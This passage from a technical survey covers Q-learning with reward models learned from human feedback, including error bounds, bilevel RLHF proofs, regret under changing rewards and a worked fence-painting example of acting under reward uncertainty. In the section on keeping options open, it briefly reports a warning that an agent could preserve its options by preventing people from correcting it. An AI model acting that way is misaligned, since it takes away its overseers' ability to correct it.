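People care less about errors in the Q-values than about how well the agent behaves. Suppose the reward estimate settles within δ of the true reward everywhere and the agent ends up with the best policy for the estimate. A short argument limits what it can lose under the true reward:

1. Scoring the truly best policy with the estimate instead of the true reward lowers its value by at most δ ÷ (1 − γ), because each step's reward changes by at most δ.
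2. Scored with the estimate, the agent's policy is at least as good, because it is the best one for the estimate.
3. Scoring the agent's policy with the true reward again lowers its value by at most another δ ÷ (1 − γ).

The total loss is at most 2δ ÷ (1 − γ), which is 2 in the example. This is a fifth of the largest possible value, so the guarantee is useful but not strong.

The argument applies only once the reward has stopped changing. If the reward is still changing and all we know is that each Q-value is within 1 of its correct value, the agent might choose an action that is worse by 2 at every step, for a total loss of 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20. Csáji and Monostori also start from errors in values and get a limit of 18 for a similar policy. Both figures exceed the largest possible value, which is 10.

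If the best action is worth enough more than the others, errors in the Q-values cause no loss. In the household example, going to the kitchen is worth 9 and sweeping is worth 5. If each Q-value is wrong by at most 1, the robot's estimate is at least 8 for going to the kitchen and at most 6 for sweeping, so it still chooses the kitchen.

Csáji and Monostori also ran experiments, which suggest that the harm is typically far below the worst case. They used SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that learns the values of the policy it follows, in 1,000 random grid worlds. The reward was 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for hitting a mine and −5 for each step. The average total reward was 55.5 when nothing changed. It fell to 42.7 when every reward could shift by up to 50 at each step, and to 16.7 when the probability of landing on a random neighbouring square varied between 0 and 0.5. This is encouraging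 for reward learning, which does not change the transitions. However, the shifts in the experiments were random and redrawn at every step, so they largely averaged out, whereas a reward model tends to make the same mistake each time.

### The worst error may be where nobody looks

In all these bounds, δ is the largest error over every state and action. Suppose a reward model is wrong by 0.1 on 999 of 1,000 state-action pairs and by 0.9 on the last one. Its average error is about 0.1, but δ is 0.9, so the limit on the Q-value error is 9 instead of the 1 it would be if every error were 0.1. Tests on held-out comparisons measure something closer to the average error than to δ. The proof in *RLAF* has the same gap between typical and worst-case accuracy, since it assumes the learned total is accurate for most trajectories in the data, not for every trajectory the agent could produce.

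The reward model's underestimates are also more likely to last than its overestimates. When the model overrates an action, the agent tries it, people see the result, and their feedback corrects the model. But the agent avoids actions that the model underrates, so people may never judge them. Suppose the dishes are worth 10 but the household robot starts with an estimate of 3. It values the trip to the kitchen at 2.7 and sweeps instead. If the owner only comments on what the robot usually does, the estimate stays at 3 and the robot sweeps forever. If it had started at 8, it would have valued the trip at 7.2, washed the dishes and learned their true worth from the owner's feedback.

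Occasional random actions satisfy the convergence theorem's condition on exploration, but they don't fix this unless people also judge the robot's visits to the kitchen. Without those judgments, the robot may go there infinitely often and learn an accurate Q-value for a reward of 3.

With a fixed reward, Q-learning can converge even when the agent's Q-values determine its behaviour. Watkins and Dayan's theorem allows any behaviour that keeps trying every action in every state. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²*, proved how fast tabular Q-learning converges when the agent picks actions mostly in proportion to the exponential of their current Q-values. Human feedback makes convergence harder because the Q-values also affect the reward estimate. They determine the agent's behaviour, which determines what feedback arrives, and that feedback changes the reward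 estimate, which in turn changes the Q-values.

### Letting the reward move more slowly

If people judge a fixed set of clips, the Q-values do not affect whether the reward estimate converges. The relative speed of the two learning processes then affects only how long the Q-values lag behind the reward estimate. Relative speed matters more when feedback depends on the agent's behaviour, because neither process can converge completely before the other.

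Two-timescale learning updates the Q-values and the reward estimate at the same time, but takes much smaller steps for one of them. The slower one changes so gradually that the faster one can almost settle before it has moved much. The reward estimate should be the slower one, because designers want to know whether people like the behaviour that the current estimate leads to, and the agent only shows that behaviour once its Q-values have adjusted to the estimate. If the reward estimate changed faster, people would be judging behaviour left over from earlier estimates.

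The looping state from the discussion of outdated Q-values shows how much slower the reward has to be. Suppose its reward drifts by d with every update and the step size is α. The Q-value then settles into a constant lag of

d ÷ ( α × (1 − γ)² )

At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, a drift of d = 0.001 per update leaves the Q-value wrong by 1, and a drift of 0.0001 leaves it wrong by 0.1. The error depends on d/α, so it goes to zero only if d/α does.

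Hong, Wai and colleagues (2022), in *A Two-Timescale Stochastic Algorithm Framework for Bilevel Optimization*, analysed this arrangement for bilevel problems, in which an outer problem depends on the solution of an inner one. In the setting where they proved the fastest convergence, the outer step size shrinks like 1/k and the inner one like 1/k^(2/3), where k counts the updates. Ignoring constant factors, the outer step is a tenth of the inner one after 1,000 updates and a hundredth after a million. A reward estimate that averages all its scores already slows down in the same way as the outer step, because the kth score moves it by about 1/k. Revising the reward at fixed intervals, as the projects in the previous section did, gives the Q-values time to adjust but doesn't by itself make later revisions smaller.

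Hong and colleagues' proof requires the inner problem to be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Q-learning doesn't minimise such a function, but using a Q-table gives it two similar properties. Each reward has exactly one set of optimal Q-values, and when the reward changes, these values change by at most 1 ÷ (1 − γ) times as much (Theorem 12).

Convergence of the reward estimate is harder to guarantee. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the fast and slow processes both stay within bounds and converge, even when consecutive experiences depend on each other, as an agent's do. But the theorem assumes that if the fast process were always settled, the slow one would approach the same resting point from any start. The robot whose owner only comments on its usual behaviour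 has at least two resting points, one where it sweeps forever and one where it washes the dishes. Revising the reward slowly might help the robot settle, but cannot ensure that it ends up washing the dishes.

### What the bilevel analyses prove

Several groups have tried to prove results about the full loop between reward and policy by treating reward learning as the outer problem and policy learning as the inner one. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, note that methods such as PEBBLE treat the clips as fixed when fitting the reward model, although changing the reward changes the policy and therefore the clips that people see next. Their outer objective is the average log-probability that the reward model assigns to people's answers about clips from the policy trained on its reward. The gradient of this objective has an extra term for how the policy responds to the reward.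 On three simulated robot tasks with simulated teachers, their method reached good performance with up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods.

After T reward updates, the average squared gradient of the outer objective is provably at most a constant divided by T. The reward parameters therefore approach a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, but there may be better rewards further away. The proof assumes exact gradients, which no real system has. It also assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition for the inner problem, which means the gradient can be small only when the policy's value is close to the best possible.

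A proof that the method converges does not show that it learns what people want, because the reward that maximizes this objective may not be the true reward. When two clips are equally good, people choose between them at random, so the best possible log-probability is log 0.5, or about −0.69. An agent that always behaves well produces many such pairs. A reward that makes the agent behave erratically can score higher, close to 0, because the clips differ widely in quality and people's choices are easy to predict.

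Later work relaxed the assumptions. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) identifies the inner problem as the main difficulty and handles it by penalising policies that fall short of the best one. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) derives the outer gradient without assuming that the inner problem is convex. *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) covers neural networks and proves that the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows like 1/ε^3.5. Its algorithm comes closest to deep Q-learning, because it estimates Q-values with a replay buffer and a target network. However, it then uses these estimates to update a separate policy by gradient, and the proof applies to that combination.

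*On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lowered the growth in the number of samples to 1/ε³ for continuous states and actions, again with a PL assumption. At that rate, halving the error takes 8 times as many samples, compared with about 11 times at 1/ε^3.5.

Assumptions of this kind are hard to avoid because a tiny change in the reward can change which policy is best. The household robot should sweep if the dishes are worth less than 5 ÷ 0.9 = 5.56 and go to the kitchen if they are worth more. At exactly 5.56, both are optimal. The optimal Q-values change smoothly through this point, but the robot's behaviour changes abruptly, and so does the feedback. Choosing actions with probabilities that vary smoothly with the Q-values makes the change more gradual, but the robot then sometimes chooses worse actions.

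Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, avoid the jump by evaluating the policy that a fixed training algorithm returns on average, rather than the exactly optimal one. To find out how this average changes with the reward parameters, they replace each reward with a random signal that has the same mean. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, for example, a reward of 0.5 becomes 2 with probability 0.625 and −2 with probability 0.375. The parameters then affect training only through known probabilities, so they can easily estimate the gradient without assuming a unique best policy.

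Their setting is also harder because the policy must satisfy a constraint such as a safety budget. The number of samples grows like 1/ε⁸, so halving the error ε takes 256 times as many. These sample counts cannot be ranked directly because ε measures different things in different papers, but growth at the eighth power would require far too many human labels.

Nearly all of these results are about policy gradients. They don't show that Q-learning converges when its own behaviour determines the feedback, and they don't settle the open question about advantage feedback.

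### Rewards that never settle

If the reward keeps changing for as long as the agent runs, there are no final Q-values to converge to. Researchers then measure dynamic regret, which is the total reward the agent misses compared with following the best policy for each episode's reward. To bound this regret, they limit how much the reward changes in total. The variation budget Δ is the largest change in any reward at each step of the episode, summed over all steps and episodes. For example, a revision that changes some reward by 0.1 at each of 10 steps adds 1 to Δ. Δ also includes changes in the transition probabilities.

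The main Q-learning result is for an algorithm called RestartQ-UCB, which Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, describe and try to improve. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm divides training into equal blocks of episodes.
2. At the start of each block, it resets every Q-value to the highest total that the remaining steps could earn and forgets all its data.
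3. Within the block, it takes the action with the highest Q-value. Updates include a bonus for actions it has rarely tried and another for how much the environment may have changed. Q-values can only fall, so an action stays attractive until experience counts against it.

With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T steps in total, its dynamic regret grows no faster than

(S × A × Δ)^(1/3) × H × T^(2/3)

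up to constants and logarithms, which is close to the best that any algorithm can guarantee. Take 5 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode, a million episodes and a budget of 10. The algorithm restarts every 10,000 episodes, and the formula gives about 2.2 million, where the most the agent could earn is 10 million.

If the budget stays fixed while training gets eight times longer, the bound on the average loss per step halves. If the reward keeps changing at a steady rate, the budget and the bound on total loss both grow in proportion to T, so the bound on the average loss per step stays constant. The agent can therefore approach ideal performance only if the changes become rarer or smaller over time. Even then, regret measures performance under the current reward estimates, so an agent with no regret could still do badly under the true reward.

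Restarting from nothing wastes what has been learned. Nonaka and colleagues propose partial restarts, which raise each learned Q-value only by the largest amount that the optimal value could have changed. If only rewards change, by at most 0.2 in total, a Q-value of 0.4 rises to 0.6 instead of the maximum of 10. They also propose adaptive restarts, triggered when recent rewards suggest that restarting would help, and selective restarts, which change only part of the Q-table. Their methods reduced dynamic regret by 74% in one simulated environment and by 91% in another, which was designed to be hard to explore. They didn't prove a new regret bound for these methods.

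Partial restarts suit human feedback particularly well. Nonaka and colleagues have to assume that the agent knows how much its environment can change, but an agent that learns from a reward model can compare the old and new models to find out how much its rewards changed. If no entry in the reward table changed by more than δ, and the Q-values weren't too low beforehand, raising every Q-value by δ ÷ (1 − γ) is enough to keep a discounted agent from overlooking an action that has become better.

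Csáji and Monostori also found that continuing with old Q-values worked much better than starting again. In their experiment, they used Q-learning to schedule jobs on 20 machines and then introduced an unexpected change, such as a breakdown or a cancelled job.

Bui, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, use a detector to increase exploration when the next state looks unlikely given past transitions. They prove better regret bounds than for the same algorithm without the detector, assuming the detector is perfect. But revising the reward doesn't make any transition less likely, so it wouldn't trigger the detector.

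### When a network replaces the table

With a network, Q-learning can fail to converge even if the reward never changes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts the classic counterexample, which Baird published in 1995. Five outer states all lead to one inner state, and updates sample the states equally often. The Q-values are weighted sums of a few features, the simplest kind of function approximation, yet the weights grow without limit. Sutton and Barto later named the cause the deadly triad, the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy learning and function approximation.

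*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) has a smaller example that is easy to check by hand. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. There is one action, every reward is 0 and γ = 0.99, so both correct values are 0. The agent stores a single weight θ and estimates the values of states 1 and 2 as θ and 2θ.

- In state 1, the target is 0.99 × 2θ = 1.98θ. The estimate is θ, so the update pushes θ up in proportion to 0.98θ.
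- In state 2, the target is also 1.98θ, but the estimate is 2θ. The error is −0.02θ, and since one unit of θ counts double here, the update pushes θ down in proportion to 0.04θ.

If 99% of the updates are for state 1, the average push is 0.99 × 0.98θ − 0.01 × 0.04θ, or about 0.97θ. With a step size of 0.1, θ grows by 9.7% per update and by a factor of about 10,000 in 100 updates. A smaller step size only slows this down. A table would be safe, because raising the estimate for state 1 would not change the estimate for state 2.

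Whether θ shrinks or grows depends on the mix of data. An agent that acts in this world soon spends all its time in state 2, where updates shrink θ towards 0. But θ grows if more than about 4% of the updates are for state 1, and a replay buffer full of early experience could easily exceed that share. Because there is only one action, the maximum in the Q-learning target has no effect, so the example applies to Q-learning without modification.

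A step size that is too large can cause a separate problem. In an example from *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), a single state leads back to itself with a reward of 0, a feature of 10, γ = 0.9 and a step size of α = 0.5. Each update multiplies the weight by 1 − 0.5 × 100 × 0.1 = −4, so any nonzero weight grows in magnitude without bound. A step size of 0.01 fixes this by multiplying the weight by 0.9 instead, which shrinks it toward 0.

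Liu and colleagues, building on work by Meyn in 2024, proved that Q-learning with weighted features does not diverge if the agent learns from its own behaviour, mostly favours actions with higher Q-values, explores a little, and becomes less sensitive to differences between Q-values as the weights grow. But the proof only shows that the weights end up within some bounded region, not that they are correct, and it doesn't cover replay buffers. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a provably stable variant with a target network and a cap on the estimated values. Halving this variant's error, excluding the part imposed by the features, takes about four times as many samples.

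Both results are for a fixed reward. A changing reward makes divergence easier to trigger, as the two-state example shows. If θ starts at 0, every target is 0 and θ stays there. But if the reward model mistakenly gives state 1 a reward of 0.01 for a single update, θ rises to 0.001. Even if the model returns to the correct reward immediately, θ passes 10 about 100 updates later. If the Q-values were stored in a table, the effect of the same mistake would fade. Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents learned with a network and a reward that changed every 100,000 steps, so divergence is not inevitable in practice, but no theorem here explains why their Q-values didn't diverge.

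## Choosing actions while the reward is uncertain

An agent has to act long before its reward estimate settles. Two agents with the same posterior over the reward function can earn very different amounts of reward, depending on how they use that posterior to choose actions.

Suppose a robot can paint or wash a garden fence, which the owner wants white with probability 0.6 and green with probability 0.4. Action A paints it white, which gives a reward of 10 if the owner wants white and −10 if the owner wants green. Action B paints it green, with the rewards reversed. Action C only washes the fence and gives a reward of 3 either way. Each of these actions ends the episode. The robot can also spend a step asking the owner, which gives a reward of −1 and reveals the right colour. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

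### Five decision rules

Each rule builds Q-values from the posterior b(θ) and then takes the action with the highest one:

- Under the posterior mean, the agent runs Q-learning on the mean reward, r̄(s, a).
- Under posterior sampling, the agent draws one candidate θ from the posterior at the start of each episode, acts on the Q-values for that candidate until the episode ends, and then updates the posterior.
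- Under optimism, the agent runs Q-learning on r̄(s, a) + β σ(s, a), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the posterior and β sets the size of the bonus.
- Under pessimism, the agent runs Q-learning on the lowest reward that any plausible candidate gives to the action.
- Under belief-state planning, the agent learns Q(s, b, a), so that a change in its belief counts as a change of state.

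| Rule | A (white) | B (green) | C (wash) | Ask | Choice | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 2 | −2 | 3 | 1.7 | C | 3 |
| Sampling, if it draws white | 10 | −10 | 3 | 8 | A | 2 |
| Sampling, if it draws green | −10 | 10 | 3 | 8 | B | −2 |
| Optimism with β = 1 | 11.8 | 7.8 | 3 | 9.6 | A | 2 |
| Pessimism | −10 | −10 | 3 | 1.7 | C | 3 |
| Belief-state planning | 2 | −2 | 3 | 8 | Ask | 8 |

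Painting the fence white has an expected reward of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so an agent that follows the mean washes it instead. Posterior sampling draws white 60% of the time and green 40% of the time, so its expected reward in the first episode is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. The belief-state agent asks and then paints the right colour, which is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.

Only the belief-state agent asks. The other agents' Q-tables have no separate entry for being at the same fence after learning the colour. For these agents, asking reduces their reward by 1 and leaves them in the same state, so it always looks worse than acting at once.

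Averaging the candidates' Q-values would correctly value asking at 8, but it would value standing still for a step at 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it assumes the robot will know the colour after that step. A robot that could stand still would therefore do so forever, without learning the colour.

### The mean and the sample

Ramachandran and Amir proved that planning with the posterior mean of the reward is right when no more feedback will arrive. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, software combines these into one posterior, and the robot plans with the mean.

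The rule works badly if the robot has many fences to paint for the same owner. Washing a fence gives a reward of 3 whichever colour the owner wants, so the robot learns nothing about the colour from feedback on washing, and it keeps washing fences.

Posterior sampling does much better here if the owner reacts to each painted fence. The robot earns an average of 0.4 from the first fence, learns the colour from the owner's reaction, and earns 10 from every fence after that. After two fences it has earned an average of 10.4, compared with 6 for the robot that washes. But the first fence has a 48% chance of ending up the wrong colour, so sampling is sensible for low-stakes, repeatable tasks but a poor choice where a single mistake does lasting damage. It also needs feedback after the robot acts, and some rewards may never be observed.

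### Optimism

An optimistic agent favours actions whose reward is uncertain, so that people can judge the results. In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) added optimism to PEBBLE and called the combination RUNE. RUNE trains three reward networks on the same comparisons, starting from different random weights. The agent's reward for each step is the mean of the three predictions plus β times their standard deviation, and RUNE relabels both parts in the replay buffer whenever the networks change. Bootstrapping carries the bonus back to earlier states, so the agent will cross familiar states to reach an uncertain one.

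The bonus is small. β starts at 0.05 and shrinks exponentially, halving about every 6,900 updates at one of the rates tested. In the fence example, a β of 0.05 raises the value of painting white by only 0.49, to 2.49, so the robot still washes the fence. It would start painting if β were just over 0.1.

Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer, each with a full budget of comparisons and again with half. RUNE raised PEBBLE's average final success rate from 90% to 97% with the full budget and from 82% to 95% with half, so it did better with half the comparisons than PEBBLE did with all of them. The direction of the effect is consistent, but individual results are noisy. On the door-unlocking task with the smaller budget, success rose from 64% to 80%, with standard deviations of 40 points or more across only five runs. The feedback also came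 from a program that never made mistakes.

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, give bonuses for three kinds of uncertainty: about the reward, about what actions will do, and about long-run value. Their agent plans with a learned model of the environment:

1. It imagines 512 action sequences, each 7 or 11 steps long depending on the task.
2. It scores each sequence by its predicted reward plus the bonuses, and adds a learned Q-value for everything that comes after the last imagined step.
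3. It refines the best sequences over six rounds, carries out the first action and plans again.

Once the agent has used up its comparisons, it stops planning and follows a learned policy. On ten robot-arm tasks, UBP2's success rate averaged 76.1% over all of training, while RUNE averaged 60.8% and the same planner without optimism averaged 62.6%. The agent's comparisons also came from a simulated teacher.

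Surprisingly, the bonus for reward uncertainty seems to have contributed little. When Nabail and colleagues removed it, the average fell only to 75.5%, whereas removing the bonus for uncertain dynamics lowered it to 69.8%. Perhaps the agent gained little from seeking out uncertain rewards because its method for choosing questions already targeted them, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Optimism is sensible in a simulator, where mistakes do little harm and people will judge whatever the agent tries. If nobody judges an action, its reward stays uncertain, and the agent keeps favoring it because of the bonus until β has shrunk. With a real fence and β = 1, the robot paints the fence white despite a 40% chance of losing 10.

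### Pessimism

A designer who writes a reward for one environment may not have thought about the next one. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. They assume that a designer is more likely to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp( k × true value of the behaviour it produces in training )

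A larger k assumes a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over true rewards.

In an example from "Inverse Reward Design", a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass, and the robot later encounters lava. The training environment had no lava, so a reward that penalises it would have produced the same behaviour there as one that doesn't, and both remain plausible. Planning with the mean reward would ignore this uncertainty, so the robot samples candidate rewards from the posterior and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across them.

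This robot stepped on lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. It did so even when it had no lava detector and received each square only as a list of 50 numbers. Avoiding lava was much harder when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

The agent can assume the worst-case reward over a whole path or separately at each step. The per-step version is more cautious and worked substantially better in one set of tests. It also suits Q-learning because it gives every state an ordinary reward, whereas a worst case over whole paths may not split into rewards for single steps.

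Adding a constant to one candidate reward can change what a pessimistic agent does, but not what an agent that follows the mean does. Suppose the candidate reward in which the owner wants white gives 20 more for every action. The best colour under each candidate stays the same. But the worst cases are now −10 for white, 10 for green and 3 for washing, so a pessimistic robot paints the fence green, the worst choice on average. The averages all rise by 12, so an agent that follows the mean still washes the fence.

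This matters because human comparisons often don't determine such constants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure each candidate reward relative to a reference point, such as the robot's starting state or its typical behaviour in training. Typical behaviour worked best in their tests, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the same solution.

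Even with a good reference point, a pessimistic robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid a giant pot of gold. Pessimism also hurt performance when Nabail and colleagues reversed the sign of UBP2's bonuses after training, so that the agent avoided uncertainty. Success fell from 77.7% to 30.8% on opening a drawer and from 86.2% to 51.0% on pressing a coffee machine's button. They suspect that their uncertainty estimates indicate what is worth exploring but not what is dangerous. Pessimism makes most sense when mistakes are irreversible and the agent has nobody to ask.

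### When an answer is worth its cost

The fence robot's value of 8 depends on a perfect answer. Suppose the owner's answers are right only 80% of the time.

- The robot hears "white" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The probability that the owner wants white is then 0.48 ÷ 0.56 = 0.857, and painting it white is worth 7.14.
- The robot hears "green" with probability 0.44. The probability that the owner wants green is then 0.32 ÷ 0.44 = 0.727, and painting it green is worth 4.55.

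The average is 0.56 × 7.14 + 0.44 × 4.55 = 6, so asking is worth −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4, which is still more than washing the fence is worth.

If the answer is 70% accurate, the robot hears "white" with probability 0.54, and painting the fence white is then worth 5.56. If it hears "green", painting the fence green is worth only 2.17, so the robot washes it for 3. The average value after hearing the answer is 0.54 × 5.56 + 0.46 × 3 = 4.38, so asking is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4.38 = 2.94. This is less than the 3 from washing the fence immediately, so the robot should wash it without asking. Asking and washing immediately are worth the same at an accuracy of about 71%.

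These figures assume the robot can ask only one question. If it can ask again and the owner's mistakes are independent, then at 80% it should ask a second time after hearing "green", which raises the value of asking from 4.4 to about 4.7. At 70%, it should still wash the fence immediately.

Belief-state planning depends heavily on the model of the person. If the designer assumes that answers are always right but they are right only 70% of the time, the robot calculates an expected return of 8. On average it earns −1 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10) = 2.6, which is less than it would have earned by washing the fence.

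The expected value of information puts this reasoning into one formula:

value of information = γ Σ P(answer) V(b′) − V(b)

V(b) is the value of the best action under the current belief, and b′ is the belief after the answer. In the fence example, the expected gain from asking is 6 if the answer is always correct, 2.4 if it is correct 80% of the time and 0.94 if it is correct 70% of the time. The robot should ask if this gain exceeds the penalty of 1 for asking.

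*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language-model assistants, without Q-learning. Its system, REVOIR, lists several guesses about what the user wants, simulates the user's answer to a possible question under each guess, and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. On a benchmark of household cooking tasks with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

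REVOIR also accounts for users who correct mistakes, in which case an agent can learn what they want by acting as well as by asking. Suppose the fence owner will correct a wrong colour at no penalty and the robot can then repaint. If a wrong colour gives a reward of 0 instead of −10, painting the fence white immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 10 = 9.6, more than the 8 from asking first. Asking first is better only if the penalty for a mistake is greater than 4. In question-answering tests with one small model, REVOIR was the only method that sought less clarification overall when users could correct it. Its main weakness is that it looks only one question ahead, so it can miss the value of a question that is useful only together with another.

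### Choosing which question to ask

With a reward network, the exact value of information is infeasible to compute. Lee and colleagues point out that calculating it would mean averaging over everything the agent might do after retraining on each possible answer. Designers instead use substitutes that require less computation.

An agent can measure its uncertainty about which of two clips a person will prefer by the entropy of its predicted answer, which is highest when the prediction is 50–50, or by the disagreement between networks in an ensemble. Suppose three networks all give a probability of 0.5 that the person will prefer clip 1. Entropy is at its maximum, but the clips may be equally good, in which case the person's answer is random and teaches the agent little. If the networks instead predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the average prediction and its entropy are the same, but the networks disagree.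 At least two of them must be wrong, and the person's answer will help show which.

Neither measure depends on whether the answer would change what the agent does. Suppose the robot could also paint the fence black, which the owner would rate at −5 or −15 with equal probability. Asking about black would provide 1 bit of information, while asking whether the owner wants white or green would provide 0.97 bits. A robot that maximised information would therefore ask about black, even though neither answer would lead it to paint the fence black. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same point about demonstrations, arguing that an agent that requests them to maximise information about the reward can end up estimating it precisely in states it already knows to avoid.

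Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this difference by building a version of REVOIR that maximised information instead of value. They also tested a version that asked questions until its uncertainty fell below a threshold. With one of their models, both versions answered about as accurately as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

UBP2 is designed to concentrate questions on good behaviour. Each reward network predicts the probability that the first clip in a pair will be preferred, and the pair's score is the mean of these probabilities plus their standard deviation. The agent asks about the highest-scoring pairs from across the replay buffer. Replacing this rule lowered average success from 76.1% to 69.3%, a much larger effect than removing the reward bonus had. On the harder tasks, the rule also outperformed selecting pairs by entropy or disagreement.

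These results are better than one would expect from the formula. It gives a score of 1 both to a pair for which every network predicts a probability of 1 and to a pair on which the networks split evenly between 0 and 1, although only asking about the second pair is likely to teach the agent anything. The score also changes if the two clips swap places. A rule that fixed these problems might perform even better.

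*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) targets comparison questions at the task features that a person's earlier input left unclear. It also explains to the person which features to consider, because people answer better when they know what a question is about. In simulation, targeting the questions beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a study with real users, targeting and explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together.

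The agent also has to decide when to ask for human feedback. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalizes each question and has the agent ask only when learning stalls or gets worse. This condition is easy to calculate, but an agent that is steadily improving at the wrong task may never ask.

### Keeping options open

Sometimes the robot can simply wait for the owner to speak. Suppose standing still is free and the owner announces the colour with probability p at each step. Waiting is then worth

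9p ÷ (0.1 + 0.9p)

At p = 0.1 this is 4.7, more than the 3 from washing the fence. Waiting beats washing if p is above 0.048 and beats asking if p is above 0.44. Washing is the safe choice for reward, but it ends the episode, so the robot can no longer use what the owner says.

This is a small case of delayed specification. For that setting, Turner and colleagues derived a modified reward that combines the mean reward with the agent's future options. If every state has the same mean reward, only the future options matter. If the designer knows only the average number of steps until the announcement, Turner and colleagues recommend setting p to 1 divided by that number.

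They used this setting to test attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises actions for changing what else the agent could achieve:

R(s, a) − (λ ÷ n) Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing) |

Here R is the reward the designer wrote, λ sets the size of the penalty, and each Qᵢ contains the Q-values for one of n randomly generated rewards. In the experiments, n was 20 and the agent learned by ordinary Q-learning in two small grid worlds. In one, a careless agent pushes a crate into a corner and cannot get it out. In the other, a careless agent bumps into a person walking back and forth.

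Turner and colleagues drew 1,000 true rewards at random. They revealed the true reward after 10 of the 20 steps and compared the cautious agent with one that had pursued only the written reward. The cautious agent was better placed for 780 of the rewards in the crate world but only 493 in the other world, and the researchers don't know why the results differed. It had a large advantage in both worlds when the true reward penalised the side effect, the case the method was designed for. The experiment supports keeping options open where an action is irreversible, but offers little evidence of a benefit elsewhere. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent can keep its own options open by preventing people from correcting it.

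### Planning with too many goals to list

The fence robot has two candidate rewards, but the building game that Laidlaw and colleagues created in a version of Minecraft has more than 10⁴⁰⁰, one for each possible house. The assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each with one of ten block types (including air). Placing or removing a block earns 1 if it brings the structure closer to the plan and −1 if it doesn't.

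The AssistanceZero method uses a neural network to predict the probability of each block type at each location from everything that has happened so far. This takes 11,000 numbers and replaces a list of possible houses. The network also predicts what the person will do next, how much reward is still to come and which actions are promising. A tree search uses these predictions to simulate possible futures and choose an action, much as AlphaZero does in chess and Go. After each batch of games, the network learns to match the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the person's actions and the true plan, which is available to the software during training.

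Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a policy-gradient method, with a simulated person. PPO had to learn to guess the plan and to act on its guesses at the same time, from a very noisy reward. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing.

| Assistant | Plan completed | Person's actions | Share of plan built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
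| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training, so its advantage did not come from extra computation during the game.

They also compared AssistanceZero with an assistant that learned by imitation, first from simulated people building houses and then from recordings of a human expert helping someone. With a more realistic simulated person, the imitator built 2.9% of the plan and AssistanceZero built 26.0%. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. Players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero learned from corrections too, and if a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it often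 removed the others.

This is strong evidence that an agent can plan under uncertainty about a vast number of goals. But AssistanceZero isn't Q-learning, because it learns values from the rewards that actually followed and chooses actions by search. It also had advantages that many tasks don't offer: thousands of training goals with known answers, a reward that can be split up by block, and a realistic model of the person.

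### What a learning assistant can guarantee

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find the best policy, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove guarantees for a simpler repeated game. In each round, the person sees their own current preference and acts, the assistant responds, and both see the reward.

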